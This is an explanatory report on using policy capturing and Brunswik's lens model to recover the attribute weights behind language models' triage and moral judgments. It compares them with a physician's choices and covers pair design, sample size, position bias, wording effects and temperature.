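# Recovering the attribute weights behind a language model's value judgments with policy capturing

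## What policy capturing measures and why agreement is not enough

Policy capturing is a statistical method for finding out which factors affect someone's decisions and by how much. A researcher gives a judge (a person or a language model) a long series of cases, records the answers, and fits an equation that predicts the answers from the features of the cases. The equation shows how strongly the answers depend on each feature. Psychologists have used the method since the 1950s, often to study clinicians, and researchers have applied it to language models since 2025. They can use it to compare a model with a human expert on questions of value, such as which of two patients should wait, where the model and the expert may disagree for quite different reasons.

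A simpler comparison is to count how often the model and the expert agree. Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard Medical School, did this in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) for a common primary-care decision, which of two patients should get tomorrow's last appointment. He had GPT-4o write 1,800 short patient descriptions giving age, sex, conditions, findings and medications, then drew 200 pairs at random and decided who in each pair should come first. GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded, then each made the same 200 choices three times.

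Kohane scored the results with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two judges would reach by luck. If p_o is the share of pairs on which they match, and p_e the share on which they would match by chance given how often each picks each option, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means the judges match on every pair, 0 means they match as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they match less often than that. If each judge picks the first patient in half of 200 pairs, chance alone would produce about 100 matches, and a kappa of 0.17 corresponds to 117.

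The models reached roughly that level. GPT-4o and Claude had a mean kappa of 0.17 with the physician, and Gemini 0.23. On the pairs that a human annotator had marked as hard, the figures were close to zero (0.01 for GPT-4o, 0.06 for Gemini, 0.11 for Claude). Kohane then put 100 of his own decisions on other pairs into the prompt and told the models to generalize from them. GPT-4o's kappa rose to 0.26, while Gemini's fell to 0.14 and Claude's to 0.05. GPT-4o's rise is weak evidence of improvement because it is smaller than the spread across the model's own three runs.

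To sum up how a model responds to such a nudge, Kohane proposed the Alignment Compliance Index:

ACI = (C_after − C_before) + λ (P_after − P_before)

C is the average kappa between the model's runs and the physician's decisions. P is the average kappa between pairs of the model's runs, so it measures how consistently the model repeats its own choices. The factor λ sets how much repeatability counts relative to agreement. Kohane set it to 1 but allowed that other values were defensible.

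| Model, given example decisions | Kappa with the physician (C) | Kappa between its own runs (P) | ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 → 0.26 | −0.14 → 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.26 → 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.09 → −0.16 | −0.37 |

Because the index adds its two components, a reader who sees only the total can't tell that most of GPT-4o's score of 0.42 comes from the model repeating itself more. In another test, Kohane told the models to choose whichever patient stood to gain more quality-adjusted life years, a standard unit that counts years of life and discounts them for poor health. GPT-4o then gave identical answers in all three runs, which raised P from −0.14 to 1.00. Its agreement with the physician fell from 0.17 to 0.09, yet its index was 1.07, the highest in the study. Claude also scored above zero on this test (0.08), although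 its agreement fell from 0.17 to 0.02. Kohane does print both components next to each total, and says that consistency drove the 1.07.

The index also doesn't measure how closely a model agrees with the standard, since it records only change. On a smaller set of 20 pairs, Claude matched the physician perfectly and gave the same answers every time. Kohane then changed the standard so that patients with eye pain always came first. Claude's kappa dropped to 0.31, though its answers were still the same on every run, and its ACI was 0.00 under both standards.

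### Two ways to reach the same kappa

A more basic problem is that a low kappa can result from either inconsistency or different priorities. Suppose two judges have exactly the same priorities, but each departs from them at random on 30% of the pairs. They match when both follow their priorities or both depart from them, which happens on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. With balanced choices, that gives a kappa of 0.16, about what GPT-4o and Claude scored. Two fully consistent judges with different priorities can also match on 58% of pairs. The difference matters because taking the majority choice over many runs helps a model that is merely inconsistent, but doesn't change the choices of a consistent model with different priorities.

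Kohane's figures suggest that the models' inconsistency explains much of their low agreement with the physician. Before seeing any examples, the models agreed with the physician about as well as they agreed with themselves, or better. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.17 with the physician and −0.14 between its own runs. Some of this inconsistency may come from the setup. The models worked through a file of 200 pairs in a chat window, and if the output slipped by one row, a consistent model would look erratic.

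The physician judged the 200 pairs only once, so nobody knows how often he would have reversed himself a week later, and therefore how high a model's kappa could have been. Kohane lists whether models vary more than clinicians as an open question.

After the 200 choices, Kohane also gave each model a list of ethical principles and asked it to explain which ones it had used. GPT-4o and Claude mostly cited favoring the worst-off and maximizing total benefit. Gemini also cited favoring the worst-off, but often took that to mean the older patient. Kohane cautions that explanations produced after the fact do not establish which principles, if any, informed the decisions. He also leaves open which patient attributes do most to determine agreement. Policy capturing addresses that question using only the choices.

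### Attributes, weights and the lens

Kohane opens his paper with a 58-year-old man who has osteoporosis and high cholesterol, and a 72-year-old man whose diabetes is poorly controlled. Age, diagnosis and blood-sugar level are attributes: features of a case that may affect the judgment. (The older literature calls them "cues".) The weight of an attribute is how strongly a judge's decisions respond to it when the other attributes stay fixed. The full set of weights is the judge's policy. In its simplest form a policy is a weighted sum,

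J = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + w_kX_k

where the X's are the attribute values of a case, the w's are the weights, and J is the judgment that the policy predicts. Two judges can share a policy and still differ on a particular case, because one or both of them applied it unevenly.

A weighted sum is a strong simplification. In triage, for example, Kohane points out that a two-week-old with heart valve disease would normally go ahead of a 50-year-old with the same condition, whereas a six-year-old with mildly abnormal cholesterol would probably go after a 50-year-old whose cholesterol problem is untreated. One fixed weight for age cannot reproduce both choices, so the equation needs an extra term that lets the effect of age depend on the diagnosis.

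Policy capturing is based on the lens model of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked mainly on perception. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the original idea to his colleague Fritz Heider. The model is drawn with a column of attributes in the middle of the page, like a lens seen from the side. If a forecaster is predicting tomorrow's temperature, the attributes might include today's temperature and rainfall. A point on the left represents tomorrow's actual temperature, and a point on the right represents the forecaster's judgment. Lines from the left-hand point to each attribute show how well that attribute indicates tomorrow's temperature. Lines from each attribute to the right-hand point show how much the forecaster relies on it. An arc over the top joins the two points and represents accuracy, the correlation between judgment and truth.

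Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik, extended the model beyond perception research in 1955. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes his main example, in which ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to Rorschach inkblots. Hammond fitted one regression to the patients' measured IQs and a separate one to each clinician's estimates, then compared the weights. He wanted to know how clinicians reached their judgments, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked whether those judgments were right. He proposed to treat the clinician as "an instrument to be understood in terms of a probability model".

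The regression equations predicted clinicians' judgments well, but Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned that this doesn't show that clinicians think in regressions. Suppose the rule X + Y predicts a judge's answers with 95% accuracy. The square root of X² + Y² + 2XY predicts them equally well, because it equals X + Y whenever the total is positive. The data can't show which formula the judge is "using", and even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process. Hoffman took the term "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. In the same way, a fitted policy can describe judgments correctly without identifying the process that produces them. If a language model's fitted policy has a large weight on age, its choices vary with age, but the weight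 doesn't show what computation produces those choices.

In 1972 Hammond and David Summers argued that doing well at a judgment task takes both knowledge of how the attributes bear on the answer and what they called cognitive control, the ability to apply that knowledge consistently from case to case. This is the distinction that matters most for Kohane's puzzle. A doctor may know that blood sugar matters more than age and still give age more weight on a busy afternoon. Researchers could already separate knowledge from control numerically, using an equation that Hammond and his colleagues had introduced in 1964.

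By 1975 Hammond's group had separated cognitive control from consistency. Cognitive control, which this report calls linear fit, is how closely a judge's decisions follow the judge's own fitted policy. Consistency, or retest reliability, is how closely the judge's answers to the same cases match on two occasions. Poor reliability limits how good the fit can be, but a poor fit doesn't imply poor reliability. A judge who follows a complicated rule exactly will have perfect reliability and may still fit a weighted sum badly. It is therefore risky to infer consistency from linear fit, and better to measure it directly by repeating cases.

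Experiments on human disagreement suggest that the distinction matters in practice. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer, whose work Dhami and Mumpower review, studied pairs of people with conflicting policies who had to settle a series of cases together. Their policies grew more alike over the trials, but they kept disagreeing because each person applied the revised policy less consistently than the old one. Inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than the difference in policies did. Researchers call this false disagreement. A high kappa doesn't prove shared weights either, because false agreement can occur when attributes are correlated across the cases. For example, if the older patient is nearly always the sicker one, a judge who goes by age and a judge who goes by severity will make almost the same choices.

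### When no outcome can settle the matter

In the inkblot study, the left side of the lens was an IQ score. Triage has nothing comparable. Doctors can find out afterwards whether a patient got worse, but no later event shows whether a younger patient's extra years should have counted for more than an older patient's pain.

Hammond's group met an early version of this problem in a 1954 study by his student Herring, which asked clinicians to judge from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anesthesia but had no objective measure of the response. Hammond compared the equations fitted to the judgments of two of them, a medic and a psychologist. Later studies used experts' judgments in place of the missing outcome. Comparing a language model with an expert on value choices has the same form, with the expert's decisions on the left of the lens and the model's on the right.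 The expert standard may be one person, a panel, or a fitted equation. *What do LLMs value?* (Chandak, Healey and colleagues, 2026), for instance, compared five models' pairwise judgments of blood-sugar records with an index derived from experts.

The substitution changes what "knowledge" means. A clinician whose weights differ from those that predict IQ is mistaken about inkblots, but a model whose weights differ from Kohane's need not be mistaken about anything. A high "knowledge" score now means only that the model weighs the attributes as this expert does, although the word implies that the expert is right. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, stress that ethical dilemmas in medicine often divide reasonable physicians sharply, so a model can match one of them and contradict another. The expert's own inconsistency also now limits how much agreement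 anyone could reach, as the unpredictability of the world did before.

Kohane (2025), in *The Human Values Project*, addresses the question of whose weights to use by proposing to collect many standards. He calls for an international program to record clinical decisions, both those people make and those they think right, from lay people as well as professionals. According to Mount Sinai's *A Thoughtful Way to Adopt AI in Health Care*, the project aims to measure models' default behavior in ethical dilemmas and their capacity for alignment. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) mentions plans for tests in settings including the Indian countryside and Chinese and American cities. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports a related proposal to label clinical AI tools with the priorities built into them. A rate of agreement with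 some doctor would be little use on such a label, because it would not show a hospital whether the tool leans toward saving money or toward aggressive treatment.

Even a well-estimated weight can mix a value with a belief about facts. Hammond encountered this problem in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and the public debate mixed ballistics with ethics. He and Leonard Adelman separated the two by having policy makers identify what mattered (stopping an attacker, the severity of injuries, the danger to bystanders) and ballistics experts rate each bullet on those dimensions. Weighting the dimensions equally, they identified a bullet that both the police and the city council accepted. A triage vignette that reports only a blood-sugar reading can create the same problem. A model may put the diabetic patient first because it assigns a high risk to a day's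 delay, or because it gives any such risk a great deal of weight, and the fitted weight on blood sugar will be large in either case.

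## Choosing the attributes and building the pairs of cases

A fitted policy can only give weight to attributes that the researcher has put on the list. If an attribute that matters is missing, its influence either ends up in the unexplained part of the judgments or shows up as extra weight on a listed attribute that tends to accompany it. Helter and Boehler (2016), in *Developing attributes for discrete choice experiments in health*, warn that results from a poorly chosen set can mislead the people who act on them. (A discrete choice experiment is the health economists' version of the same exercise: people choose between described options, and the researcher infers the weights.)

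Researchers usually build the list of attributes from publications and interviews. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe this as task analysis, which means interviewing people who know the task, watching them do it, or reading records of past cases. A clinical guideline is a quicker source, but it lists what ought to matter, and a judge may respond to other things. Brehaut, Poses and colleagues (2007), in *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, allowed for this when they planned a study of antibiotics for sore throat. Their vignettes could vary fever and swollen glands, which help predict a strep infection. They could also vary the patient's sex and occupation, to see whether physicians responded to these even though they don't help predict it.

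The researcher can find more candidate attributes by asking the model and the expert to explain a few dozen trial choices and noting every attribute that either one mentions. As Kohane cautioned, such explanations don't establish what drove the choices, but this does little harm at this stage because an attribute that neither uses should get a weight near zero.

Relying on explanations alone is riskier, since some influences never come up in them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The participants had first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and safety. Response length, which the survey hadn't asked about, had the strongest association with the ratings. A difference of one standard deviation in length was associated with a difference of 5.56 points on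 a 100-point scale, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt. In triage, the equivalents would be the length of each patient's description and the order in which the two patients appear. The researcher should hold these constant, or randomize and record them.

The list also has to stay short, because each attribute adds a weight to estimate. About 70% of discrete choice experiments use between three and seven attributes, according to *Efficient and Accessible Discrete Choice Experiments* (2025).

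Three will do for a worked example, again about which of two patients should get tomorrow's last appointment:

- **Risk:** the chance that the patient will need hospital admission if nobody sees them for another week (2%, 6% or 10%)
- **Pain:** the patient's own rating from 0 to 10 (2, 5 or 8)
- **Wait:** days since the patient asked for an appointment (1, 4 or 7)

The case states the medical risk outright, following Hammond's approach to the Denver bullets. The weight on risk therefore mostly reflects the judge's values, provided that the judge accepts the stated figure.

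### Literal features or value tags

The attributes above are literal features, which the researcher can read directly from the case. Coding them as numbers assumes that equal steps matter equally, such as a change from 2% to 6% and one from 6% to 10%, unless the equation has extra terms. It also assumes that the recorded number corresponds to what the judge responds to.

Chen and colleagues' study shows how badly the second assumption can fail. They counted cautionary phrases as a measure of safety, but the count had almost no relation to how safe people found a response. They then tested whether people who said they cared more about a quality also rewarded it more in their ratings. The average effect was 0.08 rating points, indistinguishable from zero, when they measured the qualities by text features such as phrase counts, and 0.93 points when they used other participants' impressions of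 how each language model performed on each quality. Both analyses used the same people and ratings, so a researcher who had only the text features would have wrongly concluded that stated priorities had no bearing on the ratings.

With value tags, a coder marks each option as promoting a value such as autonomy (+1), violating it (−1) or not affecting it (0). This lets researchers fit one policy to cases that share no literal features, such as a psychiatric admission and an organ transplant. But the tags don't record magnitude. If seeing the higher-risk patient first counts as "prevents harm", it gets the same tag whether the gap in risk is four percentage points or eight.

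When we use tags, we also assume that the judge sees the option as the coder does. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, physicians re-tagged the ValuePrism dilemmas, which Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built, and agreed with one another on only 59% of the tags. A model that recommends holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily may give autonomy little weight, or it may not classify the hold as a violation of autonomy in a patient who can't reason clearly. The fitted weight for autonomy will be low in both cases.

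One remedy is to have each judge code the attributes itself. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had 19 language-model judges compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes and overall, then fitted each judge's overall verdicts to its own attribute comparisons. This separates differences in how judges perceive the options from differences in how they weigh the attributes. To compare a model with an expert this way, the expert has to code the cases too.

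### Pairs that force a trade-off

A pairwise choice depends on how the two options differ, which the difference vector records as the attribute values of the first option minus those of the second. Here are six pairs from the triage set, with each patient's risk, pain and wait in that order. The last column shows what choosing patient A implies about the weights if the judge follows a weighted sum exactly.

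| Pair | Patient A | Patient B | Difference vector | Choosing A implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 2, 4 | 2, 8, 4 | (8, −6, 0) | 8w_risk > 6w_pain |
| 2 | 6, 5, 1 | 2, 5, 7 | (4, 0, −6) | 4w_risk > 6w_wait |
| 3 | 6, 8, 1 | 6, 2, 7 | (0, 6, −6) | w_pain > w_wait |
| 4 | 10, 8, 7 | 2, 5, 1 | (8, 3, 6) | Nothing about relative weights |
| 5 | 2, 8, 7 | 10, 5, 4 | (−8, 3, 3) | 3w_pain + 3w_wait > 8w_risk |
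| 6 | 6, 2, 7 | 10, 5, 1 | (−4, −3, 6) | 6w_wait > 4w_risk + 3w_pain |

The choice in pair 1 shows whether a judge gives one percentage point of risk more weight (A) or less weight (B) than three-quarters of a point of pain. Each further trade-off narrows the range of weights that fit the judge's choices.

Pair 4 doesn't help narrow down the weights, because Patient A is at higher risk, is in more pain and has waited longer. The sum 8w_risk + 3w_pain + 6w_wait is therefore positive whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative. A judge who cares only about pain and a judge who cares only about waiting times would both choose A.

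The argument also holds for judges who choose with some randomness. Talebi (2024), in *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation*, gives the amount of statistical information that a choice carries in a logistic model, the usual equation for such data. For a pair with difference vector d, it reduces to

information = p(1 − p) × dd′

where p is the probability that the judge picks the first option, and dd′ is the table of products of d's entries. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the judge is evenly torn, and it shrinks toward zero as the choice becomes certain. Suppose the judge's weights are 0.3 per percentage point of risk, 0.3 per point of pain and 0.2 per day of waiting. The judge then picks A in 65% of attempts at pair 1 and in 99% of attempts at pair 4, and the factor falls from 0.23 to 0.01. What pair 4 does convey is mainly how steadily the judge follows the policy.

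Random draws often produce pairs like this. The three levels of each attribute allow 27 patients and 351 pairs. In 189 of those pairs, one patient is at least as high as the other on every attribute, and the remaining 162 are trade-offs. It makes sense to use mostly trade-offs and keep a few one-sided pairs as an attention check. *Medical Brain Drain*, a study of medical students' job preferences, dropped five students for choosing an offer that was worse in every respect.

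A trade-off can also be so lopsided that nearly everyone chooses the same way, so the researcher needs a rough idea of the weights, for example from a pilot, before building the pairs. Talebi cites evidence that a wrong guess can produce a worse design than assuming all the weights are zero, so spreading the pairs over a range of exchange rates between attributes is safer.

Age needs more care than the three attributes here, because judges may disagree about whether to favor older or younger patients. Gemini's explanations often favored the older patient, whereas a judge who counts remaining years of life would favor the younger one. The researcher can't treat a pair as one-sided on age until they know which of the two a judge favors.

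### Independent attributes or realistic ones

The 27 patients come from a factorial design, which combines every level of each attribute with every level of the others. The attributes are therefore uncorrelated across the 27 cases, so the regression can separate their effects. Brunswik thought the drawbacks of such designs outweighed this benefit. People learn which attributes go together in their surroundings and use one in place of another when information is missing. A factorial design removes those correlations and can produce cases that never occur. In a clinic that sees urgent patients quickly, few people with a 10% risk of admission will have waited a week. A physician who reads about such a patient may suspect a mistake in the record and stop judging as usual.

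Brunswik's alternative was representative design, in which researchers sample situations from the judge's actual environment. In a 1944 study of size perception, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her 180 times at random moments, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Hammond later proposed a more practical version, in which researchers construct cases that keep the ranges, distributions and correlations of real ones.

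Even researchers who follow Brunswik rarely use representative designs when they construct cases. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 143 policy-capturing studies, including 42 from Brunswik's tradition that used constructed cases. Of those 42, 79% used a factorial design and 7% a representative one. None of the factorial studies screened out unrealistic cases.

It isn't clear how much this matters. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared policies captured in both ways, with mixed results. In one, seven livestock experts seemed to use 9 to 11 attributes when judging 64 constructed pigs, but fewer than three when judging photographs of real ones. There were only eight photographs, too few for a regression to detect many attributes, so the result is weaker support for Brunswik than it appears. In another study, business students' weights on two attributes of cars changed with the design,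 yet both sets of weights predicted their ratings of further cars equally well.

Attributes are often correlated in realistic cases, which makes their weights harder to estimate precisely. An attribute's tolerance is the share of its variation that the other attributes can't predict. In a linear regression, the variance of an estimated weight is proportional to 1 divided by the tolerance. Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, took their cases from real emergency admissions and found tolerances between 0.18 and 0.47. At a tolerance of 0.18, a researcher needs more than five times as many cases to estimate a weight as precisely as with uncorrelated attributes.

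Yang and colleagues tested another kind of realism, how the cases are presented to the judge. They asked 97 nurses, 63 of them students, to say whether patients were at risk of acute deterioration. Each nurse judged 25 written cases and then, five to seven days later, the same cases on a computerized mannequin with audible breathing and a bedside monitor. The cases gave five vital signs drawn from a national guideline, and five of the 25 were repeats. Because the researchers knew what had happened to the real patients, they could score accuracy as the correlation between judgments and outcomes. They also computed the matching index (G), the correlation between the judgments predicted by two fitted policies. Here one policy was fitted to the nurse's answers and the other to the outcomes.

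| | Written cases | Mannequin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (r_a) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Matching index (G) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Agreement on repeated cases | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Accuracy fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the nurses' weights, because the matching index (G) fell while consistency showed no significant change. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself, because the fall in G was borderline (p = 0.051 on one test and 0.033 on another) and the study measured each nurse's consistency with only five repeated cases. The fitted equations also reproduced the typical nurse's answers almost perfectly in both formats, probably because there were only 20 different patients to fit.

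Still, the study is relevant to the expert standard. Written cases are normal input for a language model, but a physician usually sees the patient in person. A policy captured from a physician's answers to written vignettes may therefore differ somewhat from the one that physician follows in the clinic.

### When two attributes always move together

Correlation is most extreme when two attributes always vary together. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed language models 5, 20 or 40 choices that a fictional user had made between two AI tools, in which each moral value always came with the same surface feature. In one example, the user prefers tools that avoid harming people over tools that correct past errors, but the harm-avoiding tools also always adapt to the user, while the others behave the same for everyone.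 They then swapped the surface features, so that the harm-avoiding tool behaved the same for everyone, and asked which tool the user would choose.

If the two entries of a difference vector stand for the value and the surface feature, every example has the vector (1, 1). The user's choices show that w_value + w_surface is positive, but any split of that sum between the two weights fits them equally well. The swapped pair has the vector (1, −1), so the answer depends on which weight is larger.

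On average, the nine models chose the option that fitted the value only 30% of the time, and all nine were below 50%. Adding examples made little difference (31% with the fewest, 30% with 20 and with 40), as expected when every example has the same ambiguity. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the rate to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

These results don't reveal the models' own values, since the task was to predict someone else's choice and the examples supported either answer. They also can't be compared directly with human results, because although people in a validation study picked the option that fitted the value in 91% of trials, the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are no longer current.

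The design itself is useful for building triage pairs. Pair 1, in which risk and pain favor different patients, separates those two attributes in the same way. A reasonable compromise is to start from realistic patients, add pairs that separate the attributes of most interest, and remove combinations that a clinician finds absurd. Brunswik did something similar in a study of faces, leaving out unrealistic ones that a full factorial design would have included.

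Selecting pairs can create correlations that weren't there among the patients, so the correlations to check are those between the columns of difference vectors. For example, keeping only the 162 trade-offs in the triage set produces a correlation of about −0.36 between any two columns. The resulting tolerance of about 0.6 is manageable and higher than any in the nurses' study.

### How many pairs to use

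Yang and colleagues cite a rule from Ray Cooksey's 1996 textbook on judgment analysis, which recommends 5 to 10 cases per attribute, or 15 to 30 for the triage set. Their own study shows why this can be too few. It had five attributes and 25 cases, which nominally met the minimum. But repeated cases arguably don't count toward it, the attributes were correlated, and Cooksey meant the rule for linear regression, not the logistic regression that yes-or-no answers require. Yang and colleagues had to drop one attribute, the patient's level of consciousness, to get usable estimates.

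Discrete choice researchers often use a rule by Johnson and Orme:

N ≥ 500c / (t × a)

N is the number of respondents, c the largest number of levels of any attribute, t the number of choices each person makes, and a the number of options per choice. *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch* gave each woman ten choices between two options, with at most three levels per attribute, so the rule gave a minimum of 75 women per group. Orme advised at least doubling the result.

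The rule fits a single judge poorly. With N set to 1, the triage set would need 750 pairs, more than twice as many as exist. The formula amounts to requiring each level to appear about 500 times in the pooled data, which is reasonable for a survey of a population but not for one physician. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, a review of such studies, cautions that rules of thumb like this are not meant to be strictly accurate.

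A better estimate uses the expected weights. Talebi gives the number of passes through a set of pairs needed for a weight to reach statistical significance:

passes ≥ 1.96² × V / w²

Here w is the expected weight and V is the variance of its estimate after one pass. With the weights assumed earlier and pairs drawn at random from the 162 trade-offs, the formula gives about 63 pairs. This number is set by waiting time, which needs the most pairs because its weight is the smallest. With 63 pairs, there is only an even chance of detecting that weight. An 80% chance requires about 130 pairs, or a little over 40 per attribute. Smaller weights or more strongly correlated attributes would require more pairs. Too few cases also bias the matching index, as discussed later.

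In practice, the expert's patience limits the number of pairs. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares people's and models' answers to the same vignettes. The researchers gave the models every combination of attribute values, while the people may have rated only a sample chosen to be large enough to estimate each effect. In a triage study, the model can likewise judge all 351 pairs and the physician a well-chosen 130, as long as the researcher compares their policies on the pairs that both have judged.

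## Collecting repeated choices from the model and the expert

To capture a language model's policy, the researcher has to ask about the same pair several times and change one thing at a time. A single answer may depend on chance, on which patient the prompt lists first, or on the phrasing of the case.

For the triage set, a workable plan looks like this:

1. Fix the exact model version, the prompt and the settings, and record them with the date.
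2. Start a new conversation for every query, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.
3. Show the model all 351 pairs in both orders, ten times each, which takes 7,020 queries.
4. Reword about 50 of the pairs without changing anyone's risk, pain or wait, and show these in both orders too.
5. Give the physician the 130 selected pairs, and repeat 30 of them on a later day.

### Repeats, order and wording need separate tests

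A model that always picks whichever patient is listed first gives the same answer each time the researcher repeats a query, so its retest reliability is perfect. But it picks the other patient if the researcher swaps the two, and the researcher learns nothing from its choices about how it weighs risk, pain or waiting time.

Real models can pick the same option almost every time when the options are evenly matched. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios with a stated expected return and standard deviation. In some pairs the two portfolios were identical. Seven of the twelve models chose one of the two more than 99% of the time, on average.

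Showing both orders lets the researcher cancel such a bias. Let g be the log-odds that the model picks the first-listed option, meaning the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Buchanan and Foster's correction is

corrected gap = ½ (g_original − g_swapped)

Suppose the model's weights give patient A in pair 1 an advantage of 0.6, and being listed first adds 1.0 for either patient. Then g is 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 when A is listed first and 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 when B is. The model favors the first-listed patient in both orders, but half the difference between the two values of g is still A's true advantage of 0.6.

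The correction assumes that first place is worth the same in both orders, and it works poorly on sampled answers when the bias is large. If first place were worth 4.0, the model would pick A 99% of the time when A came first and 3% of the time when A came second. With ten repeats in each order, the model would most likely pick A all ten times when A came first and never when A came second, so the counts would not show its preference for A.

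The direction of the bias is hard to predict. According to *GYROval* (2026), the bias is specific to each model, and telling the model that the options are in random order doesn't remove it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found that the same model could favor the first option under one pair of labels and the last option under another.

Huang's results, from 1.35 million trials on ten models, are also a reason to ask "which patient?" instead of "should patient A go first?". A yes-or-no answer mixes the judgment with any bias toward the word "yes", the option printed first, or endorsing whatever the question proposes. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off looked almost unbiased when Huang compared "do you approve?" with "do you oppose?". But when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels, the model showed a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, on a scale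 with a maximum of 1.

The effect of wording should be tested separately. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. They repeated each query three times, made trivial edits such as changing the weather, and retold the story from another point of view. For a smaller sample, they also moved the instructions, unchanged, from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions.

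| Model | Repeats disagreed | Changed after trivial edits | Changed with point of view | Changed when instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 7% | 17% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6% | 7% | 23% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 8% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10% | 8% | 30% | 21% |

GPT-4.1 was the most repeatable of the four models but also the most sensitive to where the instructions were placed. Near-identical repeats therefore show only that a model answers one particular prompt consistently, which isn't enough to establish a stable policy. The 39% probably overstates the problem for triage, since the models had five verdicts to choose from and the smaller sample deliberately included many cases with less stable verdicts. In Chandak and colleagues' clinical dilemmas, rewording changed fewer than 9% of choices, compared with 3% for plain repeats.

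In the triage set, the researcher could replace "6% risk" with "6 in 100 similar patients", or turn a table of attributes into a paragraph. A clinician should check that each new version still describes the same patient. Fitting a separate policy to each wording is useful because it can reveal a weight on pain that doubles when the case is in prose, which matters more than a few scattered reversals in choices.

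Repeatability also depends on temperature, a setting the researcher controls that determines how much randomness goes into a model's output. For a one-word answer, the log-odds of a choice are the difference between the model's internal scores for the two options, divided by the temperature. With an advantage of 0.6, as before, the model picks the favored patient 65% of the time at a temperature of 1, and two repeats match 54% of the time. At 0.25, it picks that patient 92% of the time, and two repeats match 85% of the time. The relative weights are the same at both temperatures because temperature rescales all the weights equally.

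A temperature of zero should in theory make every repeat identical, which would hide the difference between a near tie and a firm preference. A temperature of 1 is more informative for fitting weights, but to compare the model's consistency with the physician's, the researcher should use the temperature at which people will run the model.

### Reading the model's answer

The plan above estimates each choice probability from ten sampled answers. Reading the probability directly takes fewer queries. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt asks for only "1" or "2", a single query gives the probability of each. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes these probabilities as a good approximation of how often each answer would appear over many identical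 queries. They also solve the problem of large position effects, because they distinguish 99.9% from 99%.

Not every provider reveals token probabilities, and the first token isn't always the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes how a reply may open with a phrase such as "I believe", or with "A" as an ordinary English word rather than an answer label.

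The model can also answer in free text while a second model records the decision. Huang checked this method with transcribing models from two families, which agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. The free-text method is slower, but it works with any provider and lets the model reason before deciding.

Deciding whether to let the model decline is harder. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the story, without asking for a verdict, 21% of the replies contained no verdict, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Chandak and colleagues removed their instruction to choose but left the two recommendations in the prompt, and about 99% of replies still picked one. The format of the question seems to matter more here than the instruction to choose.

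A forced choice is better for estimating weights because, if the model can decline and does so mainly on close calls, the remaining pairs will make it look more decisive than it is. But forcing an answer can make the model appear to have a preference where it would normally give none. A separate run in which both the model and the physician may answer "no preference" would show how often this happens.

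Reasoning before answering changes relatively few choices. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models on 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and with it off (or at its minimum). The majority verdict changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and on 9% for Qwen3.5. Simple repeats disagreed on up to 7% of scenarios, and answers varied somewhat even at a temperature of zero, so part of the apparent effect of reasoning may be noise.

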